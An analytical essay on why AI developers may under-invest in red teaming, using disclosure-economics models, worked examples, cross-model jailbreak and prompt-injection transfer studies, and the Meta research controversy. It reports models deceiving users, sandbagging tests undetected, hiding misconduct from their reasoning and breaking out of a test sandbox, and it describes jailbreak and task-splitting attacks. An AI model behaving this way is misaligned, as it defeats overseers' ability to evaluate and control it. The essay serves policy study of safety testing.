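# Why AI developers may hold back on red teaming: public findings, free-riding rivals and possible remedies

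## What red teaming finds and who gains or loses from it

Red teaming, also called adversarial testing, means attacking an AI system or provoking it to misbehave in order to find its flaws. Companies that build large AI models do it before and after releasing a model, and they cite the results when customers or governments ask whether the model is safe. But a published flaw may drive customers away, serve as evidence in a lawsuit, or save a competitor the expense of finding the same flaw. A developer that expects this has a reason to test less, which would leave it knowing less about its own product.

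The term "red teaming" comes from the US military, which had some of its own people play the enemy in war games. The colour refers to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, describe how the term spread to computer security, where red teams break into an organisation's systems the way a thief would, and then to AI, where its meaning widened. An AI red team may look for security holes, but it may also try to get a model to produce hateful, false or dangerous text before an ordinary user or a criminal does.

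### Who does the testing

Developers do much of their red teaming in-house. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model with different safeguards, the company ran most of the tests itself. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and their results.) Anthropic also hires crowd workers through outside platforms and pays specialist firms to attack its safeguards. Gillespie and colleagues describe how more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the largest language models at the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023. Some developers pay a reward, or "bug bounty", to outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic has used a live bug bounty to test how its models cope with hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models.

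These groups get very different amounts of time and access. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises. Crowd workers and conference volunteers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and could reach the model only through its ordinary interface. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release, and hand-picked experts sometimes got a version without its safety guardrails. People with little time tried whatever was easy to provoke, so the harder risks could go untested.

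What red teaming achieves also depends on who employs the testers. Staff testers know the system best, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that non-disclosure agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. Feffer and colleagues thought that internal teams would probably never recommend blocking a release because they have a conflict of interest. They thought outside teams might recommend it but usually lack the power to enforce it.

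### What a finding looks like, and what can follow

A finding is a flaw, dangerous capability or misbehaviour that a test reveals, and in the simplest case it is a transcript. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 US crowd workers held short conversations with Anthropic's early models and tried to make them behave badly. At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks. Anthropic used these findings to make its assistant less harmful. It trained a second model on the workers' choices to score replies for harm, then used those scores to train the assistant. Larger assistants trained this way were harder to attack than smaller ones, but larger plain language models were not.

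Findings from 2026 are harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's contractors, spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on known software weaknesses. It reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one showed the model finding and patching a weakness, which its policy allows, and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into pieces that were each harmless on their own. Only four of those ten ended in a working attack, each time with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging tests of its own model. The company whose product is under test usually decides whether results like these count as 11 findings or none.

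A clean result is even harder to interpret. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a 2025 essay based on a workshop on AI testing that red teaming can prove that a system has weaknesses but not that it has none. How reassuring a clean result is depends on how hard the team looked.

A developer can respond to a finding in several ways, one of which is to repair the flaw. OpenAI used automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many tasks. It then extended its safeguards to cover more of these jailbreaks. When it built its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retried the jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure they still failed.

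The developer can also hold the model back. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led to that, although all six found problematic behaviour. But in September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the public account of the decision, which counts against the prediction that a company's safety staff will never support one like it.

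Developers can choose how much of what red teaming finds to make public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports both good and bad results. The model resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, but its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct, and when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Anthropic's system card describes an incident in which an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a hole in its isolated test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic published the incident even though it rated the severity as low. Developers can also publish a report with passages blacked out, as Anthropic did with its *Risk Report* (2026), or publish nothing. Only three of the six early exercises gave the public specific examples of the harmful behaviour.

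### Three separate decisions

A developer decides whether to test, how hard to look, and whether to disclose what it found. People often confuse these decisions. A developer that says "we red team our models" has told us only about the first. If its system card reports no alarming results, the model may be sound, but the search may also have been cursory or the reporting selective. Laws can blur the decisions too. A rule that requires developers to publish whatever they find covers only disclosure, because a developer that never tested has nothing to publish.

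The decisions do affect one another, though, because a developer chooses how much to test while expecting to publish the results, bury them, or lose control of them. If it expects bad results to harm it badly once they are out, it can avoid that harm most easily before the test, by testing less.

### The developer's calculation

Suppose that a developer cares only about its own interests. It will run a test if

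F + G − B − R > C.

F is the value to the developer of the fixes that the test makes possible. G is the gain from good news, such as a customer who signs because the model did well in the test. B is the loss from bad news, such as cancelled contracts, legal damages or a late launch. R is the loss from helping rivals, who may learn from the published results and close a gap. C is the cost of the test in staff, computing and fees. Nobody knows the results in advance, so F, G, B and R are expected values, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The left-hand side is the private value of the test.

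The social value of the same test is what everyone gains from it, including users, rivals and bystanders. Each term is different when measured this way.

| Term | For the developer | For everyone together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F, fixes | Fewer failures to pay for | Larger, because users and bystanders escape harm too |
| G, good news | More sales, more trust | Smaller, because some of those sales come from rivals |
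| B, bad news | Lost sales, damages, a late launch | Smaller, and sometimes a gain, because buyers can avoid the flaw |
| R, help to rivals | A shorter lead | Usually a gain, because rivals' users get safer products |
| C, cost | Staff, computing, fees | The same |

An invented example shows how much a test's value to the developer can differ from its value to everyone. Suppose a test costs $3 million. The developer expects to gain $6 million from fixes and $1 million from good news, and to lose $4 million to bad news and $1 million to rivals. The test's private value is 6 + 1 − 4 − 1 = $2 million, which is less than its cost, so the developer skips it. Suppose also that the fixes would spare the developer's users $10 million of harm, and that rivals, having learned of the flaw, would spare their own users $3 million. If the money that good and bad news move between companies cancels out,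 the test is worth 6 + 10 + 3 = $19 million to everyone together, far more than it costs.

If the same developer can keep bad results to itself, B and R fall to zero, the private value rises to $7 million, and the test goes ahead. That figure is a little too high, since G should shrink when buyers know that the developer publishes only flattering results and discount the good news. The fixes keep their value whether or not outsiders hear of them, but the other three items on the left-hand side depend on what outsiders learn, so a disclosure rule can change how much testing takes place.

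The inequality also applies to the second decision, whether to continue a test for another hour once it has begun. Most of G arrives early. CSET observes that people tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe, and an outsider usually cannot distinguish a week's search from a month's. Further hours add little to that reassurance, but each could produce another finding, which would allow a fix but also bring bad publicity. A developer that expects the publicity to outweigh the benefit of the fix will test, but stop soon. Published figures on effort, like the hours and request counts in Anthropic's system card, make stopping early easier to detect. Such figures are far from universal. Feffer and colleagues found complete costs for none of the six exercises they examined.

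Private value can also exceed social value. Because G consists partly of customers won from competitors, a developer may run more tests than anyone needs if those tests reliably produce good news. Feffer and colleagues raise a similar concern when they warn that red teaming can verge on "security theater". Publishing findings can also do harm. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that their collection of attacks could help someone train a more harmful model, but they judged that the benefit of releasing it was greater.

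### From "will not share" to "will not look"

Researchers were worried about these incentives before ChatGPT was released. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by a large group from universities and AI companies, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) discussed the sharing of AI "incidents", meaning undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes or could cause harm. The organisation that shares an incident bears the downsides, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from the case benefits. They wrote that developers therefore have an incentive, by default, to report mostly or only good outcomes. They proposed reducing the downsides of sharing, for example through a neutral third party that would collect incidents under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names.

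The same report discusses red teaming separately from disclosure, and the obstacles there are different. Developers cannot foresee every flaw, and few of them had the necessary expertise. Brundage and colleagues came closest to the worry that developers may hold back on red teaming in their discussion of outside audits, where they noted that concerns about trade secrets and misuse can lead developers to "evade scrutiny".

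Two years later Ganguli and colleagues applied the point to red teaming. They wrote that most organisations that red team have strong incentives not to share their findings, because the material is offensive and may expose embarrassing or sensitive details about the system. They expected the problem to get worse as more capable models produced worse findings, and they called for shared norms on how to release results. But they too were writing about organisations that had already done the testing, as their own company had done extensively before publishing nearly 39,000 attacks.

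Neither work shows that a developer will test less, and reluctance to share findings does not by itself imply that it will. A company that fears publicity can run every test it likes and keep the results private, which preserves F and avoids B and R. Its reluctance to share would reduce testing only if it could not count on keeping the results private, or if knowing them had drawbacks even when they stayed private.

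An attempt to keep red-teaming results private can fail in several ways. A law may require publication, a court may order the company to hand over its test records, or an employee may talk to a journalist. Customers and regulators may also take silence as a sign of bad results, a possibility that economists have analyzed in detail in formal models of disclosure. Ray notes that OpenAI confirmed its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it earlier the same day.

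That case also shows that red teaming results can set a developer back even if they are never published. Once OpenAI had seen the results, its own standards stood in the way of an October launch, regardless of press coverage. A developer that had no such standards, was willing to ignore them, or had never run the tests would not have faced that obstacle. OpenAI most likely ran the tests because F can be very large. Gillespie and colleagues describe business customers asking for chatbots that do not make things up and tools that behave consistently, and a model that deceives paying customers could easily cost its developer more than a missed launch.

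## How a duty to publish can lead to less testing

If a developer keeps its bad results to itself, customers may suspect that it is hiding something. In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, showed in separate papers that this suspicion can lead firms to disclose nearly all their results without any law. Their argument assumes that customers know the results exist. When customers don't know, firms can hide bad results, and a law that requires firms to publish them can leave firms with less reason to test.

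### Why silence can look like bad news

Suppose five firms sell products whose expected harm to a buyer is $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5. Each firm knows its own figure and can prove it, and buyers know that it knows. If every firm stays silent, buyers assume the average, $3. The $1 and $2 firms then do better by publishing. Buyers now expect $4 of harm from the firms still silent, so the $3 firm publishes too. That raises the average among the silent firms to $4.50, so the $4 firm publishes, and buyers can infer that the one remaining silent firm's figure is $5. Economists call this unravelling.

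Now add five firms that have never tested their products, whose average harm is also $3. Buyers cannot tell them from firms that tested and are hiding the results. If the $4 and $5 firms stay silent, the silent group has seven members with an average harm of 24/7, or about $3.43. Publishing would make either firm look worse than that average, so both stay silent and the unravelling stops. Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024), in *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, credit this objection to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988).

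AI customers can usually tell that a large developer has done some red teaming, because it publishes a system card. But they often can't tell whether it ran a particular test, such as trying to get the model to sabotage a customer's code. So unravelling should work best for tests that customers know every developer runs, because they would notice a missing result. It should work worst for unusual tests, which may be the ones that find something new.

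### What a test is worth under each rule

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, asked how disclosure rules affect whether firms test their products. In their model, each firm makes a different product and does not know h, the expected harm to a buyer, but knows how likely each level of h is. It can learn h exactly by paying a cost k, which varies from firm to firm. Buyers value a product at what it would be worth if harmless, minus the harm they expect, so the firm's profit, π(h), falls as expected harm rises. The model first assumes that firms owe no compensation for harm.

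Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must publish h. Its average profit over all the results it might get is E[π(h)], where E stands for expected value. If the firm does not test, buyers know that it has nothing to hide. They assume the average harm, E[h], and the firm earns π(E[h]). Before the cost k, the private value of a test is

E[π(h)] − π(E[h]).

Polinsky and Shavell prove that this is always positive. After publishing, the firm could sell the same number of units as before by charging more if the news is good and less if it is bad. On average it would earn what it earned without the test. It can earn more by picking the most profitable price for each result. So in this model some firms go on testing even when they must publish everything.

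Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with a bad result can stay silent and "ride on the coattails" of firms that never tested. Buyers realise this and expect above-average harm from any silent firm. Polinsky and Shavell write this expectation as E[h | N], where N means the firm disclosed nothing. A firm publishes only if its harm h is lower than E[h | N]. A good result therefore gains it π(h) − π(E[h | N]), while a bad result gains it nothing. The value of the test is the average of these gains.

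That average is always higher than the value of a test under mandatory disclosure. Firms that test do better because they can hide bad results, and buyers' suspicion that a silent firm is hiding one hurts firms that do not test. In the developer's calculation, B (the loss from bad news) falls to zero, and G (the gain from good news) grows because the firm can prove its good results and buyers distrust silence.

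### A worked example

Suppose the product costs nothing to make and buyers' valuations of it are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A firm whose buyers expect harm h will charge (1 − h)/2, sell to a fraction (1 − h)/2 of them, and earn (1 − h)²/4. Harm is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. If buyers know the harm, the firm earns 0.25 when it is 0 and 0.01 when it is 0.8. If they assume the average of 0.4, the firm earns 0.09. Firms' testing costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1956.

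With mandatory disclosure, a test is worth (0.25 + 0.01)/2 − 0.09 = 0.04, so firms whose testing cost is below 0.04 will test. They make up 0.04/0.1956, or about 20%, of all firms.

With voluntary disclosure, the share of firms that test depends on how much harm buyers expect from a silent firm, which depends on how many firms test. If half of them test, a quarter of all firms find good news and publish it, a quarter find bad news and hide it, and half know nothing. Buyers then expect harm of (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4)/0.75 = 0.533 from a silent firm, which earns about 0.054. A test has an even chance of raising profit from 0.054 to 0.25, so it is worth 0.098. That is half of 0.1956, so half the firms do test, as assumed.

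This section compares the two rules by welfare, defined as the value buyers get from the product minus the harm it does them and the cost of testing.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a test to the firm | 0.040 | 0.098 |
| Share of firms that test | 20% | 50% |
| Welfare before testing costs | 0.147 | 0.155 |
| Testing costs | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Welfare after testing costs | 0.143 | 0.131 |

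Mandatory disclosure cuts testing by more than half but still yields higher welfare than voluntary disclosure. When buyers judge harm correctly, welfare is 3(1 − h)²/8, which averages 0.195 for a firm that tests and publishes and 0.135 for one that does not test. A published test is therefore worth 0.06 to the firm and its buyers together, so ideally the 31% of firms that can test for less than that would do so. Mandatory disclosure leads to less testing than this ideal, while voluntary disclosure leads to more, because firms will pay up to 0.098 for a test, partly to avoid the suspicion that comes with publishing nothing. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) likewise finds that sellers who may keep quiet spend too much on acquiring information.

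The totals also don't show who bears the losses. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that hides a harm of 0.8 makes 0.054, while its customers lose a combined 0.035.

### When voluntary disclosure wins

Polinsky and Shavell's main result is that either rule can produce higher welfare. Mandatory disclosure leaves buyers better informed about what firms know and spares untested firms from unfair suspicion. Voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, and some of them find good news that buyers would not otherwise hear.

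They illustrate this with a market in which 90% of buyers value the product at 5 and 10% value it at 7. Harm is either 4 or 6, and a test costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1. If harm is 4 in 80% of cases, the firms with cheap tests run them under both rules, and mandatory disclosure does better, by 0.79 to 0.70, because buyers learn the bad results as well as the good.

If harm is 6 in 75% of cases, the ranking reverses, and welfare is higher under voluntary disclosure (0.163) than under mandatory disclosure (0.15). Most buyers then avoid any product not shown to be safe. Under mandatory disclosure a test is worth only 0.175, so no firm pays even 0.2 for it. Under voluntary disclosure it is worth 0.218, so half the firms test, and those that find low harm can sell to everyone. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. Their examples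 suggest that the case for voluntary disclosure is stronger when buyers presume a product is dangerous and a good result would open up a large market.

### Making firms pay for harm

Polinsky and Shavell then add liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. Firms in the model take exactly the required care, so they never pay. Buyers still bear the harm, and the results above still hold.

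Under strict liability, the firm pays for all harm, however careful it was. Buyers stop caring about the risk because they expect full compensation, so publishing a result neither wins nor loses customers, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The firm still wants to know h to set its price. In the worked example, the firm now pays for harm out of its revenue, its profit is still (1 − h)²/4, and a test is worth 0.04 whether or not the firm must publish. About a fifth of firms test, the same as under mandatory disclosure. Strict liability removes the reason to hide results, but it doesn't restore the extra testing that firms did when they could profit from hiding them.

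Both results depend on strong assumptions. One is that firms can pay for all the harm they cause, but an AI developer whose system contributed to a disaster might go bankrupt before compensating everyone. Another is that firms choose their level of care before they test, so courts in the theoretical model never consider what a firm did about a flaw it had found. The fear that a test record will help someone win a lawsuit is a separate deterrent to testing.

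### How well the model fits AI

The economic model includes only harm to buyers, but AI can also hurt people who never bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack that an AI system helped to carry out. Suppose that each test in the worked example also led the firm to fix something that would have hurt bystanders, whether or not it published the result. If each fix were worth more than about 0.043 to bystanders, voluntary disclosure would be better overall than mandatory disclosure, because it produces so many more tests. That threshold is below the 0.06 that a published test is worth to the firm and its buyers, and for an AI system that can break into computer networks, the benefit to bystanders could easily exceed 0.06. Publication can also protect bystanders directly if it warns them in time to defend themselves, which would favour mandatory disclosure.

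The model also leaves out repair. A firm that learns its product is harmful can only change the price. Suppose instead that a firm that finds a harm of 0.8 can remove it for free. Every firm that tests then ends up with a harmless product, a test is worth 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 under both rules, and 82% of firms test. The disclosure rule makes no difference because firms that test have no bad news to hide. AI developers fall between these two cases. OpenAI could extend its safeguards to cover the jailbreaks it had found, but it dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra rather than ship a model that deceived people. This suggests that a duty to publish only the flaws that remain at release would discourage testing less than a duty to publish everything the developer ever found.

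If repair is expensive, a duty to publish gives a firm that has already found a flaw more reason to fix it. In the example, a repair raises profit from 0.01 to 0.25 if the firm would otherwise have to publish, but only from 0.054 to 0.25 if it could otherwise keep the flaw secret. But firms that never look for flaws won't find any to fix. Wong and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Kalkanci and Plambeck in which disclosure mandates can increase the harm that a company's suppliers do, because managers choose not to learn about it.

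The model also assumes that buyers are suspicious when a firm publishes no result. Many people who use a chatbot have never opened a system card and would not notice that a result was missing. If buyers in the example infer nothing from silence, a test is worth 0.08 under voluntary disclosure and 41% of firms run one. Firms no longer test just to avoid suspicion, and total welfare is the same under both rules, at 0.143. But customers of a firm that hides a harm of 0.8 now lose 0.075 in total, about twice as much as before, while the firm makes 0.09. This favors mandatory disclosure for anyone who cares more about users than about developers' profits.

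The assumption that firms can prove good news fits AI worst. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a reputable outside body could vouch for the test results, but no one can vouch that a red team would have found nothing if it had kept going. Suppose that buyers only half believe a clean result and expect a harm of 0.2 when the truth is 0. A good result then brings in 0.16 instead of 0.25, while a bad one still brings in 0.01. Under mandatory disclosure the test is worth (0.16 + 0.01)/2 − 0.09 = −0.005, so firms would refuse it even if it were free. Under voluntary disclosure about a fifth of them would still test. This is the strongest argument that a duty to publish could suppress red teaming in particular.

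Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can find out, at least sometimes, whether a firm has test results. They note that if the state could control whether firms test, it should require disclosure as well, since firms could not then avoid bad news by not testing. In practice, government requirements to test are narrow. For example, US bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

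### When outsiders can see whether a firm has looked

A developer can also publish how hard it searched for flaws, as Anthropic does when it reports how many hours a contractor spent and how many requests it made. Wong and colleagues found that whether this openness leads to more testing depends on what the firm already knows.

In their model, a company can pay to investigate the social and environmental damage its supplier causes. The more it spends, the more likely it is to obtain conclusive evidence. A policymaker decides whether outsiders can see how much the company spent and whether the company must publish any evidence it finds. The company cares about its market value, which falls in direct proportion to the damage that outsiders expect.

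| Rule | Company that knows nothing about its supplier | Company that already knows the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible effort, mandatory disclosure | Does not investigate | Outsiders can learn everything |
| Visible effort, voluntary disclosure | Does not investigate | Outsiders learn only part |
| Hidden effort, mandatory disclosure | Does not investigate | Outsiders learn only part |
| Hidden effort, voluntary disclosure | Investigates | Outsiders learn only part |

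A company that knows nothing expects good and bad news to cancel out, so an investigation costs money and gains it nothing on average. If outsiders can see that the company spent nothing, they know it has nothing to hide and don't hold its silence against it. It investigates only if outsiders might suspect it of hiding something and it can keep bad evidence to itself. When Wong and colleagues let the company prove how much it had spent, even that incentive disappeared, because the company could spend nothing and prove it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, by contrast, firms do test under mandatory disclosure, because they can adjust their prices to the result.

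A company that already knows whether its supplier is clean has different reasons for investigating. If the supplier is clean, the company can investigate thoroughly and visibly, because anything it finds will help it. A company with a dirty supplier would risk exposure by doing the same. Outsiders can therefore infer which suppliers are clean from how much each company spends on investigating, but only if companies must publish what they find. Otherwise a company with a dirty supplier could investigate just as visibly and hide the evidence.

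An AI developer usually knows something about a model before red teaming starts, from training it and from its staff's use. If it already suspects that the model deceives users, requiring it to disclose both its testing effort and its findings should make that suspicion harder to hide. For flaws that nobody has thought of, the same requirements could in theory remove the incentive to look. I expect that effect to be weaker in AI than in the theoretical model, because it depends on outsiders treating a developer that openly did not test as no worse than average. Customers and governments that ask for red teaming don't seem to think that way. Wong and colleagues also measured only how much outsiders learn, not the harm that an investigation might prevent.

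### Meta's research on its users

There is little direct evidence on whether forced disclosure reduces testing. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million previously withheld reports of problems with medical devices. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%. This was mainly because firms reacted to news about their competitors' products, and less because they could no longer withhold news about their own. The study also measured innovation, and a firm can innovate less without testing less.

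A closer parallel comes from social media. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal research that Frances Haugen, a whistleblower, had leaked from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In that research, 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram added to their distress at times when they were already unhappy with their bodies. The day after the article appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told senior colleagues by email that recent events had made him consider changing the company's approach to such research. The email became public in 2026 through a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, and The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* quotes it at length.

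Zuckerberg thought that Meta's rivals were escaping criticism by not doing this kind of research. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," he wrote, and this had "worked surprisingly well for them". In Polinsky and Shavell's terms, Apple was getting the benefit of the doubt that goes to a firm with no results. At least two executives replied that the research should continue. One of them, Javier Olivan, called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to problems with a clear link to Meta's products. Executives considered options including disbanding the teams that studied sensitive topics, but decided to centralise them, which would give the company more control over who saw the work.

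Meta's critics say it went much further than that. According to TechCrunch's *Meta suppressed children’s safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, the company changed its policy on researching sensitive topics six weeks after the leak. In a letter to Zuckerberg released by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025), US senators described allegations from six whistleblowers, mostly about virtual reality products, that Meta's lawyers had altered, blocked and shut down work on teenagers' safety. Researchers reportedly could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. When staff asked why, the lawyers reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" and the risk to Meta's reputation. If these accounts are accurate, Meta kept its researchers from asking some questions at all, rather than only declining to publish the answers.

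Meta called the allegations a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. It told TechCrunch that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues connected with its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, some of them on youth safety. It also said that privacy rules require it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Cayce Savage, a former Meta researcher, rejected the company's account in written answers to the Senate, published as *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025). The figure of 180 alone can't show whether research shrank, since that also depends on how many studies Meta approved before the leak and how many it refused or narrowed afterwards.

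Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "block" and "limit" their research, specifically to limit the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. She ruled that Meta could not use lawyer-client confidentiality to withhold the documents. Meta disagreed, saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In July 2026 an appeals court refused to intervene, holding that the ruling was not a clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). Williams needed only probable cause to rule as she did, so her finding is weaker than a trial verdict that Meta had covered anything up.

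One of the most damaging allegations against Meta concerns research that ended a year before Haugen's leak, so the leak cannot have been the reason it ended. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. School districts suing Meta allege that it shut the research down after seeing these results. Meta's spokesman said that it stopped because the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). If the school districts are right, Meta had reasons to stop the research even while it could still expect to keep the results private.

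The leak seems to have changed how some people at Meta think about publishing. A senior data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because the leak had shown how others would misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, invested heavily in researchers after Meta began clamping down on its own, CNBC reported in March 2026 in an article excerpted on a blog by Currier.

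## How rivals benefit from one developer's testing

Zuckerberg's complaint about Apple was that a company can avoid criticism by not doing research. Such a company may also benefit from what its competitors' research finds. Economists call the part of a test's benefit that goes to other firms a spillover, and they call relying on it free-riding. Red teaming has large spillovers because AI models from different companies share many weaknesses. Spillovers give a developer a reason to test less only if it loses something when its rivals gain, or if it can wait for somebody else to test.

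### What passes between developers

Rivals benefit most obviously from learning about the attacks a developer finds. Once one developer has found a way past its model's safeguards, any other developer that hears about it can try the same attack on its own model with very little effort. Rivals can also learn from fixes. For example, a rival that knew how OpenAI had extended its safeguards to cover universal jailbreaks could skip much of the trial and error.

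Test tools also pass from one developer to another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked AI agents, models that act on a user's behalf, for example by sorting email or editing code. The attackers hid hostile instructions in material the agents read. The organisers then published the software for running such tests.

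Rivals may gain more from learning which dangers are real than from learning about any single attack. Until somebody has seen a model deliberately do badly on a test, a developer can't be sure that checking for this is worth the money. When OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could do it undetected, every competitor had a reason to check. Testers also take some of what they learn with them. Rehse, Valet and Walter, in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (2024), point out that testers who learn to break one model may be able to use the same skills on similar ones.

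Those who run a test can partly control how much rivals learn from it. The organisers of the agent contest gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They gave the full set only to the UK and US government institutes that test AI. They released 95 attacks to the public, all of which had failed against every closed model. So a developer did not receive the attacks that had worked on its main competitors' models, although the organisers offered to run the full set against a model on request.

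### How often an attack works on another company's model

Developers would have found the attacks they did not receive very useful. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models in the contest and on two others. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to beat, and only 44 of these attacks had originally succeeded against it. Those 44 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks often failed when rerun even on the model they had originally beaten, so these rates are about as high as an attack can achieve.

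In the other direction, attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. They succeeded between 25% and 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. The developer of the most robust model therefore helps its rivals a lot through its testing and gets little back. These rates may be somewhat too high, because contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to use on the next. The models also date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

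An earlier and larger contest, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), produced the same pattern. Across 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, attacks that worked on robust models usually carried over to weaker ones, and models from the same company tended to have the same weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models and found, more generally, that jailbreaks carried over well between any two models that represented text internally in very similar ways.

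Some attacks that work on one model fail on others. At its main difficulty levels, *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on AI agents that make payments against 14 models. Only 83 of the attacks led any model to make an unauthorised payment. Of those, 43 worked on only one model, and none worked on more than five.

Attacks that work well on one model can also work well on another, but their ranking may change. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and tried thousands of jailbreak prompts on each. The tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke another, trained separately on different data, about 92% as often. But when two models came from separate training runs on the same data, the most effective type of attack was the same for both in only 27% of pairs. A developer can learn from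 its rivals which attacks to try, but it still has to test them on its own model to know which ones work.

A free list of promising attacks lets a developer find each flaw with less effort, and the developer may respond by looking for more flaws. The spillover may therefore replace less of the developer's own testing than it first appears to.

### Why rivals' gains need not reduce testing

Suppose there are five developers. Each unit of testing effort by any of them is worth 10 to the tester and 10 to each of its four rivals. A developer that puts in e units of effort pays e²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If the five choose efforts e₁ to e₅, the first developer's payoff is

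10(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅) − e₁²/2.

The developer controls only its own testing, e₁. One more unit of testing brings it a benefit of 10 and costs it about e₁, so it stops when e₁ reaches 10. The other four developers do the same.

Now suppose that developers can't learn from each other's testing. One more unit of testing still brings the tester 10, so each developer still stops at 10 units. The spillover therefore doesn't reduce testing, and it makes every developer better off, because each earns 450 with it instead of 50 without it.

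The spillover raises the ideal amount of testing. One more unit is worth 10 to each of five developers, or 50 altogether, so to maximise their joint payoff each would put in 50 units and earn 1,250. Testing is far too low at 10 because nobody pays the tester for what its rivals gain. Taking those gains away from the rivals wouldn't increase testing.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) similarly finds that an AI developer may invest too little in safety because the companies that build products on its model don't fully pay for the benefit they get from that investment.

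### When a rival's gain is the tester's loss

A developer tests less if it competes with its rivals for the same customers. Suppose the tester loses a fifth of whatever each rival gains, because a rival with a safer model can win some of its business. Each unit of testing gives the four rivals 40 in total, so the tester loses 8. Its net gain is then only 2 per unit, so it does 2 units of testing instead of 10. If it lost a quarter of each rival's gain, it would not test at all.

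There is some evidence that companies think this way about safety. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay its author calls speculative in places, lists reasons for an AI developer to keep safety research to itself. Business customers want reliable models, so a developer may not want to share what makes its own reliable. If regulation tightens, a developer that can already comply will have a head start. The essay cites a 2025 interview study in which staff at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. The evidence is more mixed in AI, as the essay also reports a senior Anthropic researcher's 2023 account that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially.

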